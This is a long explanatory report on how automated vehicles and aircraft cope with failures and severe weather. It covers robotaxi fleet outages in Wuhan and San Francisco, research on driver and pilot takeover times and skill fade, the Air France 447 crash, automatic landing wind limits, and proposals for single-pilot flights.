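Many cars in a fleet can also fail at once when the traffic lights are working. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, began to stall on roads in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars from a local fleet of over 1,000 were affected, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026).

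Some cars stopped on expressways. There were minor collisions but no reported injuries. Some passengers were stuck for more than an hour, and one needed half an hour to reach customer support, according to a journalist quoted in ForkLog's *Apollo Go Robotaxi Malfunction Leads to Road Accidents*.

Police blamed a "system failure" but were still investigating the cause. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue" and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also suspected a communication breakdown. It is unclear from these accounts whether the fault lay in the mobile network, Baidu's servers or the cars' software.

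So many cars failing at once very likely had a shared cause. If each of 1,000 cars had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening, the fleet would average one breakdown, and 100 together would be practically impossible. More remote staff might have shortened the waits in San Francisco, but they could not have restored a failed network or server in Wuhan. A hurricane could cause both problems at once by knocking out traffic signals and damaging the network the cars need to reach remote staff.

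### What Waymo and the city changed

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars ask remote assistance fewer questions. By the end of January, it had a system for marking an area as blacked out, so that cars there would treat dark signals as the result of an outage. At the March hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that cars could then cross without contacting remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is a sensible change, and in the queue example, asking much less often helps about as much as doubling the staff.

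The message works only if it reaches the car and covers the right streets. Waymo could send the information before a hurricane, but would not know exactly which signals would fail. The car would still need help with fallen trees, flooded lanes and police officers directing traffic.

Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which addresses Koopman's criticism if someone acts on it quickly. The company gave hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. But at the hearing, its representatives wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond.

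Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Reuters that the federal government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman favoured extra permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco asked the state to make companies write emergency plans, test them in exercises with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow.

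Waymo opposed state regulation of its incident planning and required response times for customer support. In its reply of 13 February, included in the trade union SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), Waymo argued that such rules would add costs and reduce flexibility. Staffing needs do change as cars improve, which is a good argument against requiring a fixed number of agents per car. It is a less convincing argument against a required response time, because the company could choose to meet it by adding staff or reducing the number of questions.

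Moving stranded cars is another unresolved problem. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company relied too heavily on first responders. One idea was to pay workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars. If each retrieval took 45 minutes, ten crews would need almost five hours to collect 63 cars. In a flood, crews might not be able to reach the cars at all. Waymo has its own roadside team, but The Verge's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* describes a remote worker asking a 911 dispatcher to send officers to drive away a car that could not turn around.

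Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, contrasted California's 30-second limit for answering emergency officials with the roughly 50 minutes one city employee had spent on the phone in December. Emergency no-go zones could keep more cars from arriving, but a message to clear an area can't move a car that is stuck inside it. The city sent two such messages about the fire near Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., and a Waymo car was still completely blocking the street at 5:43.

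### Trouble again on the Fourth of July

Three days after California's emergency provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

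Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the cars had stopped in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). His letter also cited reports that manual overrides for public safety staff "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). If the reports were right, the last step in the firefighters' procedure had failed too.

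The crowds would have caused long delays even without robotaxis, and the city's transport agency apologised for its failures that night. Uber also blamed Waymo, but the two compete for passengers. The jam, like the cars that stalled in floods in November, shows that fixing one shared cause of failure leaves the fleet exposed to others. It doesn't show that the blackout remedies failed, because crowds rather than dark signals set it off.

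Batteries could also go flat in a hurricane, because evacuation traffic can keep cars on the road for hours. A car that reached its depot after the storm might not be able to recharge there, because the depot could lose power too, as Waymo's facilities did early in the December blackout.

Emergency officials have given mixed accounts of whether Waymo is improving. In a private meeting with federal regulators, Carroll described "backsliding" on some earlier improvements, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Her department later told WIRED that talks with Waymo since the blackout had been productive and aimed to establish clear ways to escalate problems. Both accounts could be true if the company became easier to reach while its cars caused more trouble on the street.

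Waymo has grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation. Cummings estimated that delays involving a stuck Waymo last about 20 minutes on average. San Francisco now keeps robotaxis out of areas around large events, which reduces the number that can get stuck there together. A city expecting a hurricane could do the same with evacuation routes and the streets around hospitals if it acts before the network fails.

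## Experiments on drivers and pilots who must take over

A driver behind the wheel or a pilot in the cockpit may be no more dependable as a backup in a hurricane than remote staff, even though they can take control without a phone signal. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Experiments on drivers and pilots have since tested several parts of her argument.

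### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but loses the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so taking over requires more skill than normal operation.

Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills fade without use, especially the timing and size of corrections. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing. People who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas a driver who looks up from a film has seconds. Telling operators to watch constantly doesn't help much, because even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half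 an hour when very little happens.

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system in a rising crosswind steers further and further into the wind, and the driver notices nothing unusual until the system reaches its limit. The driver must then steer constantly just to go straight. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In this case, the car could show the driver how hard it was steering.

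Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. A car that drives itself on ordinary days and hands over only in a violent storm is a good example.

### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds across the studies and their test conditions, but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

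Drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over when they were holding a phone or another device, and 1.19 seconds longer when their eyes had been closed beforehand. They responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over. They also responded 1.41 seconds faster to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see, though few studies tested this.

Heavy rain could shorten or lengthen the time a driver needs to take over. Drivers who have seen the sky darken may expect a request to take over, and in a handful of studies drivers who could anticipate one responded about half a second sooner. But a driver who looks up at a windscreen covered in rain will probably need longer to find the lane and the car ahead.

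Many experiments put drivers under time pressure, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take control from a car doing 70 mph when they felt it was safe. The median time was 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest takeover lasted almost 26 seconds, during which the car would have travelled about 800 metres.

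An average is a poor guide to cases like that one. Reaction times often roughly follow a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the time has a bell-shaped distribution. The number of standard deviations between a given time, t, and the median is then:

z = ln(t / median) / σ

Among drivers watching the road, the middle half of the times spanned 1.63 seconds, which gives a σ of about 0.26. For a takeover of ten seconds:

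z = ln(10 / 4.56) / 0.26 ≈ 3

On this curve, only about one takeover in 700 would last longer than ten seconds, the minimum time a driver normally has under UN Regulation 157 before the car starts to stop. A 26-second takeover would be rarer than one in a billion, yet one occurred among roughly 300. The slow drivers may have chosen to wait, since nothing forced them to hurry. Even so, a manufacturer that planned from the median and the typical spread would badly underestimate the slowest responses. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a statement about the research, advises designers to consider the whole range of times as well as the average.

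*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared these results with those of 12 people driving a Tesla on English motorways with Autopilot engaged. The median takeover on the road took 3.1 seconds, and the slowest took 15. Real traffic may have made people quicker, but the tests differed in other ways too. The Tesla drivers had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could also take control with the brake pedal or steering wheel, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a tablet.

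Eriksson and colleagues found a strong correlation between times in the simulator and times on the road, and concluded that simulators are useful for this research. But they had sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest first, and almost any two sorted lists correlate strongly. Their result suggests that the two sets of times had similarly shaped distributions, but it doesn't show that a person who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

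### After the driver has taken control

Most of these experiments stop timing at the driver's first action, such as turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured what happened over the next minute. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 mph. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes. On another, it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

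For the first ten seconds after the switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections. The car stayed close to its line, probably because it was still on the heading the automation had set. Drivers then made many more corrections, and the car wandered more within its lane. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre. In a hurricane, a strong gust could easily hit during the first ten seconds, when the driver is barely steering.

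A driver can respond quickly without understanding the situation. Researchers use the term situation awareness for the ability to perceive one's surroundings, understand them and predict what will happen next. Louw and colleagues explain that automation lets drivers attend to other things, which can weaken all three abilities. On a flooded road, a driver who brakes two seconds after an alarm without knowing what set it off could stop in the deepest part of the water or in front of a lorry.

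Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) therefore covers takeover performance as well as takeover time. It notes that drivers given more time generally take longer to respond but perform better.

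### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots have far more training than drivers and much longer experience of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. In two sessions that took about five hours in total, the pilots flew a realistic simulator with different parts of the automation turned off.

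The pilots' hand-eye skills held up fairly well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control inputs to make, turned off. Yet the group made few serious errors when flying this way. They did worst with some of the automation still on. During a missed approach, in which the pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, pilots who steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle strayed more than 10 knots from their target speed in 12 of 32 cases. Without those aids, they did so in only 2 of 32. Flying with partial automation was apparently harder than flying with none, which matters because gusty winds make missed approaches more likely.

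Mental skills had faded much more. When pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Seven missed the starting point for the missed approach by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. The pilots still knew how to tune the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

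The hardest test was a fault that made every airspeed reading wrong, similar to the one that preceded the crash of Air France 447 in 2009. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, and 15 eventually diagnosed it. But 15 also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column when the wings are close to losing lift. Half set it off at least four times, and one 13 times. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training did no better than the others.

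Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. The pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76, though with 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The correlation doesn't prove that daydreaming had eroded their skills, since less able pilots might be more prone to both.

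The experimenters deliberately made the task harder than normal flying in some respects. They turned off the system that warns of instrument failures and told the copilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions. A full crew would probably have done better.

### Surprise and unpredictable training

Psychologists distinguish startle, a rapid stress response to something sudden or threatening, from surprise, a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. A thunderclap can startle a pilot who knows what it is. An airspeed reading that falls while the engines are at full power may surprise a pilot without startling them, and they then have to find a new explanation for what the aircraft is doing.

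In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how airline pilots recovered from stalls they expected and stalls that surprised them. The pilots performed worse when surprised and found the recovery more mentally demanding, even though they had learned the procedure. They didn't report more stress, probably because they knew they were safe in a simulator.

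Pilots normally know what to expect in their standard tests, and often in the training for them. Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable practice would help. They gave 20 airline pilots 14 practice runs with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten knew in advance which failure to expect and repeated similar runs. The other ten faced a changing mixture of failures, winds and visibility, and at the start of each pair of runs they knew only that something would go wrong.

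Both groups then flew a circuit at an unfamiliar airport in a moderate crosswind. One engine gradually lost power, the other briefly faltered, and the rudder lost most of its effect before landing. The pilots whose training had been unpredictable understood the problem better and performed better, although they had taken longer to identify failures during practice. Varied practice may have taught them which signs mattered, and they couldn't assume that the last solution would work again.

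However, Landman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither group had practised. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reports the same pattern in 21 pilots, but it probably describes largely the same experiment and so adds little independent support. The tests also came straight after the practice, whereas a pilot might not face a real emergency for years.

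The table brings together the main experiments.

| Experiment | Who took part | What they had to do | How long it took | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 4,556 people in 129 studies | Take control after an alert or hazard | 2.72 s on average | Some never responded |
| Eriksson and Stanton | 26 drivers in a simulator | Take control without hurrying | Median 4.6 s watching the road, 6.1 s reading | Slowest took almost 26 s |
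| Eriksson and colleagues | 12 drivers on motorways | Take control of a Tesla | Median 3.1 s | Slowest took 15 s |
| Merat and colleagues | 37 drivers in a simulator | Drive after automation switched off | 35–40 s to steady control | Unsteady steering and wandering gaze |
| Casner and colleagues | 16 airline pilots | Fly and navigate with less automation | Graded on errors | 15 set off stall warnings |
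| Landman and colleagues | Airline pilots | Recover from expected and surprise stalls | Graded on performance | Worse recovery when surprised |
| Landman | 20 airline pilots | Land with engine and rudder failures | Unpredictable group slower in practice | Predictable group did worse in the related surprise |

### What simulators leave out

People in a simulator know they can't drown or crash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this could make drivers slower than they would be in real danger, because they have less reason to hurry. But fear could also slow people in real danger by making it harder to think through a confusing failure. The 2017 stall experiment can't settle this, because the surprise didn't make its pilots feel more stressed.

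Simulator experiments also leave out most of the boredom of real driving. At 70 mph, each drive in the experiment by Merat and colleagues would last about 47 minutes, and in one of them the driver had to take over every few minutes. Eriksson and Stanton had the car request a change of control every 30 to 45 seconds. A driver in a real storm might get their first request in months, after several hours on the road. Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, and the practice probably made them quicker. The published averages also left out people who never responded, although a sleeping driver is one of the most dangerous cases.

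Motion is harder to reproduce than the view. Eriksson and Stanton's simulator didn't move. Merat's and Landman's did, but a moving platform can travel only a short distance before it has to return to the middle, so it can imitate the start of a jolt but not the sustained forces of severe turbulence. Such turbulence can make instruments hard to read and controls hard to reach. In a real storm, a driver may also have to cope with roaring wind, frightened passengers and tyres that have lost their grip.

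Some of these gaps lengthen the measured times and others shorten them, so adding a fixed number of seconds to a simulator time doesn't convert it into a hurricane time. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. If reading delays drivers' takeovers in a calm simulator, it will probably delay them in a storm too.

### Better preparation, or no handover

A car can use cameras to check whether the driver is watching the road. In the experiment by Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off when drivers looked away, and by the third switch-off about half of them had learned to keep their eyes on the road so that it would stay on. But this gives drivers control when they aren't watching the road, and they steered worse afterwards than when the automation switched off on a schedule. It would be safer for the car to sound a warning and keep driving until the driver was ready. A camera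 also can't detect whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that operators who have to keep a written log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Earlier warnings would help more. If a driver needs 40 seconds to regain steady control at 70 mph, the warning has to come about 1.25 kilometres before conditions become too difficult for the car. That is far beyond the range of the car's own sensors, but weather radar, forecasts and reports from vehicles ahead could give enough notice. Drivers tend to use the extra time. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, drivers given a 60-second countdown took control after an average of 19.8 seconds. This delay is fine if they spend it checking their mirrors and working out where the water is.

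Regular manual practice is a sensible remedy for pilots. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice at navigation and fault diagnosis, possibly on computer-based simulators, and some flying without the flight director. Landman's results suggest that airlines should also vary the failures used in training and give pilots less warning of them. Private drivers have no equivalent programme. They can drive manually on ordinary days, but this won't teach them to handle a flooded motorway, and practising on a real one would be reckless. Even a good simulator can't prepare people for faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

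A Level 4 car avoids the handover by stopping itself. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the straightforward answer where stopping is simple and cheap, but stopping in a flood may be neither. Removing the driver can also shift the takeover problem to remote staff. A remote assistant who answers a request from an unfamiliar car has had no time to become familiar with the street, the weather or what the car has been doing.

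An aircraft in flight can't shut down, so either the crew or the automation has to keep it under control. Bainbridge thought that people could gain time with responses they had practised until they were almost automatic, if the failure developed slowly enough. Failures that leave only a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argued, they shouldn't build the system. For an airliner facing a hurricane, the equivalent is to stay on the ground or fly somewhere else.

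## What accident reports and flight records show about pilots and automation in bad weather

Airlines mainly keep their aircraft away from hurricanes. They cancel flights, divert those already in the air and move parked aircraft to airports outside the storm's path. Dispatchers, managers and captains make most of these decisions before take-off, using forecasts. The airlines' safety record, like that of robotaxis that stay parked, is therefore little evidence of how their aircraft and crews would cope inside a hurricane. The thunderstorms, gusty winds and wet runways that airliners encounter regularly provide better evidence.

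### Automatic landing and its wind limits

An automatic landing system usually follows two radio beams from the airport, one marking the runway's centreline and the other the correct angle of descent. Close to the ground, it raises the nose, lines the aircraft up with the runway and reduces thrust. On many aircraft it also steers along the runway after touchdown. According to Airbus (2023), it is meant for landings when visibility is too poor for a pilot to land by hand.

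Two web pages for flight-simulator users, Flaps2Approach's *Crosswind Landing Techniques Part Two* and IVAO's *Airbus 320 Limitations*, list typical wind limits for automatic landing on the two most common families of airliner.

| Aircraft | Headwind | Crosswind | Tailwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 25 knots | 20 knots | 15 knots |
| Airbus A320 | 30 knots | 20 knots | 10 knots |

Some A320s have a crosswind limit of 15 knots for an automatic landing if the system also has to steer along the runway. The maximum crosswind for an automatic landing is a certified limitation rather than just advice, according to SKYbrary's *Crosswind Landings*.

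A wind of speed W, blowing at an angle θ to the runway, splits into two parts:

headwind = W × cos θ, crosswind = W × sin θ

The strongest wind that satisfies both of the A320's limits is √(30² + 20²), or about 36 knots, blowing at 34 degrees to the runway. For the 737 the maximum is 32 knots. A hurricane's sustained winds are at least 64 knots, so they would exceed the limits of both aircraft on any runway.

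Pilots can often land by hand in a stronger crosswind than the automatic system is allowed to handle. A typical limit for landing an A320 by hand is 33 knots with gusts of 38 on a runway with good braking, but it falls to 15 knots if braking is poor. Automation has the advantage in fog, but neither method is safe in a hurricane.

Manufacturers set the limits for automatic landing through flight tests and simulation. In early 2026, Boeing flew its new 737-10 in gusty crosswinds in Midland, Texas, to test automatic landing at or beyond its wind limits. Boeing's *Extreme winds put 737-10 to the test* (2026) reports that many of the tests took place in winds well above the requirement. The team had to wait for suitable weather, and forecasts became precise enough only two or three days ahead. Airbus uses flight tests to validate a simulator, then completes the assessment in the simulator because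 weight, balance, wind, altitude and runway slope all affect the landing. As with an operational design domain, an automatic landing system may still work somewhat beyond its stated limits.

Automatic landing can also fail within its limits. *Automatic Landings in Daily Operation*, a 2011 article by Norden in Airbus's safety magazine, reports that a European airline recorded 725 automatic landings over three years. Only five were unsuccessful, and none had serious consequences. Most of the landings were probably in winds far below the limit.

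Norden also describes an Airbus A340-500 landing automatically in New York with a crosswind of about 22 knots, just under its limit of 23. The aircraft had approached too fast, and something had disturbed the radio beam, possibly a jet that had just taken off. After touchdown, the aircraft veered left and hit two runway lights. The crew pushed the right rudder pedal and disconnected the autopilot three seconds after the first wheels touched down. At that speed, the aircraft could have left the runway if the crew had needed a few more seconds. The only damage to the aircraft was scraped paint. Norden advises crews to take over decisively as soon as something goes wrong instead of trying to help the autopilot with the pedals.

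### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. They turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid echoes on the weather radar, but still passed through the top of a cloud layer, with only light turbulence. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, uses flight recorder data to reconstruct what happened next.

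Airliners measure their speed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. At low speeds, the relationship is roughly:

v = √(2 × Δp / ρ)

Here v is the airspeed, ρ is the air density, and Δp is the difference between the pressure in the probe and that of the surrounding air. Ice crystals blocked the probes, and the speed on the captain's display fell from 275 knots to 60. Because Δp varies with the square of the speed, the measured Δp had fallen by about 95%, although the aircraft had hardly slowed.

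The computers detected that the speeds from the three probes disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle, leaving the pilots to fly manually. The same fault switched the flight controls from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. The switch to alternate law removed this protection, which was the pilots' main safeguard against a mistake.

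A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot at the controls instead raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds, while making large corrections to keep the wings level. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

That climb used up speed. If an aircraft coasts upwards without any net push from its engines, its new speed is:

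v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)

A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) reduces a true airspeed of about 243 metres per second to 203, a loss of about a sixth. The real aircraft lost more because drag increased as the nose rose.

| Time after autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | Second co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | Speed on the left display becomes valid again |
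| 46 seconds | Continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 min 37 s | Captain returns, with the aircraft falling at 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 min 23 s | Aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The one flying applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. BEA offers several possible reasons. The flight director had disappeared from the display and then reappeared with an instruction to climb. The aircraft was shaking, which the pilots' training material associated with flying too fast as well as with stalling. The warning had also sounded briefly at the start, which may have made it seem unreliable.

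The design of the warning then made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack readings as invalid and switched the warning off. Lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the warning by pulling back, and it stopped. A pilot who trusted the warning could easily have concluded that raising the nose was the right response.

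The computers had also detected the cause of the original problem, but they displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. Instead, the screen showed a quickly changing list of the consequences. The failure only partly met Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail in an obvious way, because the pilots could easily see that they had lost the autopilot but not why.

### Crews who kept control

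BEA used flight data and crew reports to study 13 earlier events in which A330s and similar A340s lost speed readings at cruising height. The autopilot disconnected in every case, the turbulence ranged from light to strong, and the longest continuous loss of a valid speed lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Nine of the crews got a stall warning. All 13 crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits and later got the autopilot back.

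They managed this without following the official procedure, which was to switch off the remaining automatic systems and set a specified nose angle and thrust. The flight data showed no sign that any crew had done so, and four crews did not correctly identify the problem. Most held the aircraft roughly level or descended a little. In another event in 2003, which BEA described separately, both pilots moved the controls violently and repeatedly set off the stall warning, but the aircraft's height changed by less than 600 feet.

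These 13 flights show that pilots can handle this failure, which would not be clear from Air France 447 alone. One crash in 14 events suggests a crash rate of 7%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about a third. Even 7% is probably too high, because BEA had to leave out other known events that lacked enough data, and crews may not have reported the mildest ones. But the 13 successes also hid a problem, because they gave Airbus, Air France and the regulators little reason to check whether crews used the procedure that was partly relied on to make the risk acceptable.

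### Pilot error or a failure of the system

The crash supports opposing arguments about automation. In court, Airbus emphasised what it called the crew's erratic behaviour, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Strong evidence supports part of this argument. BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in height. Small corrections to keep the wings level would probably have been enough until the airspeed readings returned.

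AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reported that France's National Union of Airline Pilots said it would be unacceptable to blame the pilots alone and ignore the wider failures. The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude or handling a loss of speed readings there. AP had also found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of speed probe since at least 2002.

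Both arguments are valid but incomplete. The pilot's inputs caused the stall, and the system had left him with the hardest job when its displays were least helpful. The more useful engineering question is whether the automation needed to disconnect at all. The emergency procedure required the pilots to hold a fixed nose angle and a fixed thrust, neither of which requires a speed reading. If its other sensors were reliable, a computer could do that for a minute, and this added automation would give the pilots time to work out what was wrong.

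A lower court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 an appeal court found them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AP reported that both companies said they would appeal. A criminal court decides liability, so its judgment can't establish how much a better display or another hour of training would have helped.

Air France had finished replacing the probes on its first aircraft two days before the crash, and it finished the rest by 11 June 2009. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, then banned the older model from A330s and A340s and allowed at most one of the three probes on each aircraft to be its successor. In December 2010, EASA also told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speed readings had been consistent for 30 seconds, because wrong readings could make the autopilot pitch the aircraft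 dangerously.

Air France gave its pilots extra simulator sessions on lost speed readings, high-altitude flight and approaching a stall. It also changed its rules so that the captain names a relief before resting. BEA recommended including surprises in training, which fits the later experiments showing that pilots recover less well from stalls they don't expect.

### One knot over the limit

In December 2018, a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 ran off the end of a wet runway at Burbank, California. A bed of crushable material stopped it, and nobody was hurt. The crew had accepted a wind above the airline's limit, and the automation had not failed.

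According to the NTSB, the pilots knew that a corporate jet had just abandoned its landing because of the wind. The controller reported a wind of 10 knots, almost directly from behind, and less than a minute later reported 11 knots. The airline's tailwind limit was 10 knots. The first officer asked the captain whether he wanted to "call it good", and the captain agreed.

The extra knot of tailwind made little difference to the braking distance. If the aircraft touched down at an airspeed of 130 knots, its ground speed was 141 knots with an 11-knot tailwind and 140 with a 10-knot one. Braking distance grows with the square of ground speed, so the extra knot added about 1.4%. The full 11-knot tailwind added about 18% compared with still air. A wet runway also makes the brakes less effective.

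A computer that applied the limit strictly would have rejected the landing, as the Southwest crew should have done. But the crew of the corporate jet had decided to go around without a new system. Both decisions appear in an accident file only because the Southwest crew ran off the runway. A crew that gives up a landing in a bad wind usually tries again or goes elsewhere, and no investigator hears about it.

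### Accidents that pilots prevent

Accident reports give a skewed picture of pilots because they leave out flights that landed safely. In a 2019 NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues note that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, a figure people have used to justify a smaller role for pilots. But the industry collects far more data on failures than on the actions that make ordinary flights succeed. The 80% figure covers only accidents, so it can't show how often pilots prevent them.

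The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which advised the US aviation regulator, the FAA, examined operational as well as safety data to find out how crews manage an aircraft's path and speed with modern automation. It produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations. Researchers can use records from normal flights to count how often crews deal with a malfunction, but it is much harder to work out from that count how many accidents the crews prevented.

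Suppose that 10 million flights produce ten accidents, eight of them involving human error, and that crews deal with some malfunction on one flight in five. They then handle 2 million malfunctions. If q is the share of these that would have ended in an accident without the crew, the number of accidents prevented is:

2,000,000 × q

Crews prevent 200 accidents if q is 1 in 10,000 but only two if it is 1 in a million, and they contribute to eight in either case. They prevent as many as they contribute to when q is 1 in 250,000. Nobody can observe q directly, because crews don't leave malfunctions alone to see what happens. Counting every malfunction as a prevented accident would greatly exaggerate the benefit, since many are minor and automation could handle some of the others.

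A count of malfunctions also leaves out much of what pilots do about weather, because a thunderstorm isn't a fault in the aircraft. On the night of the Air France crash, several other airliners at about the same height changed their routes to avoid the clouds, according to the BEA. Those crews may have prevented an accident or only avoided some turbulence. Nobody would have had much reason to examine their decisions if the Air France flight hadn't crashed.

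In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, a NASA team argues that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time on actions that make flights safer or stop problems from growing. The union has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers could test it by using flight recordings to find detours around storms, early descents and abandoned landings, then asking the crews what they had noticed and when. For a fair comparison, they would also need to check whether an automated system with the same radar picture would have made the same choices.

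### Flying with fewer pilots

Large airliners normally have at least two pilots in the cockpit, and long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have explored two ways to reduce these numbers. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, the whole flight needs only one pilot.

EASA's stated reasons for studying these ideas are potential gains in safety and efficiency, and the industry's needs. If one pilot could fly alone during the cruise, some long flights that now carry three pilots might need only two. Supporters can also point out that automation now does much of the work that once required larger crews. The case is strongest for the cruise, when pilots usually have little to do.

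EASA commissioned a study of one-pilot operations from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the simulator experiments, which covered normal flights and failures and measured workload, situational awareness and decision-making. The study concluded that, with current cockpits, one-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as those with two, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This is a weaker conclusion than finding them more dangerous, but in aviation whoever wants to remove a safeguard must prove that it is safe to do so, so the result was enough to stop the proposal for now.

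The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, accepts that automation can make a two-pilot flight safer but argues that it can't make up for the loss of one pilot. Its concerns include workload, fatigue, security, a pilot falling ill and small problems that grow because nobody else notices them.

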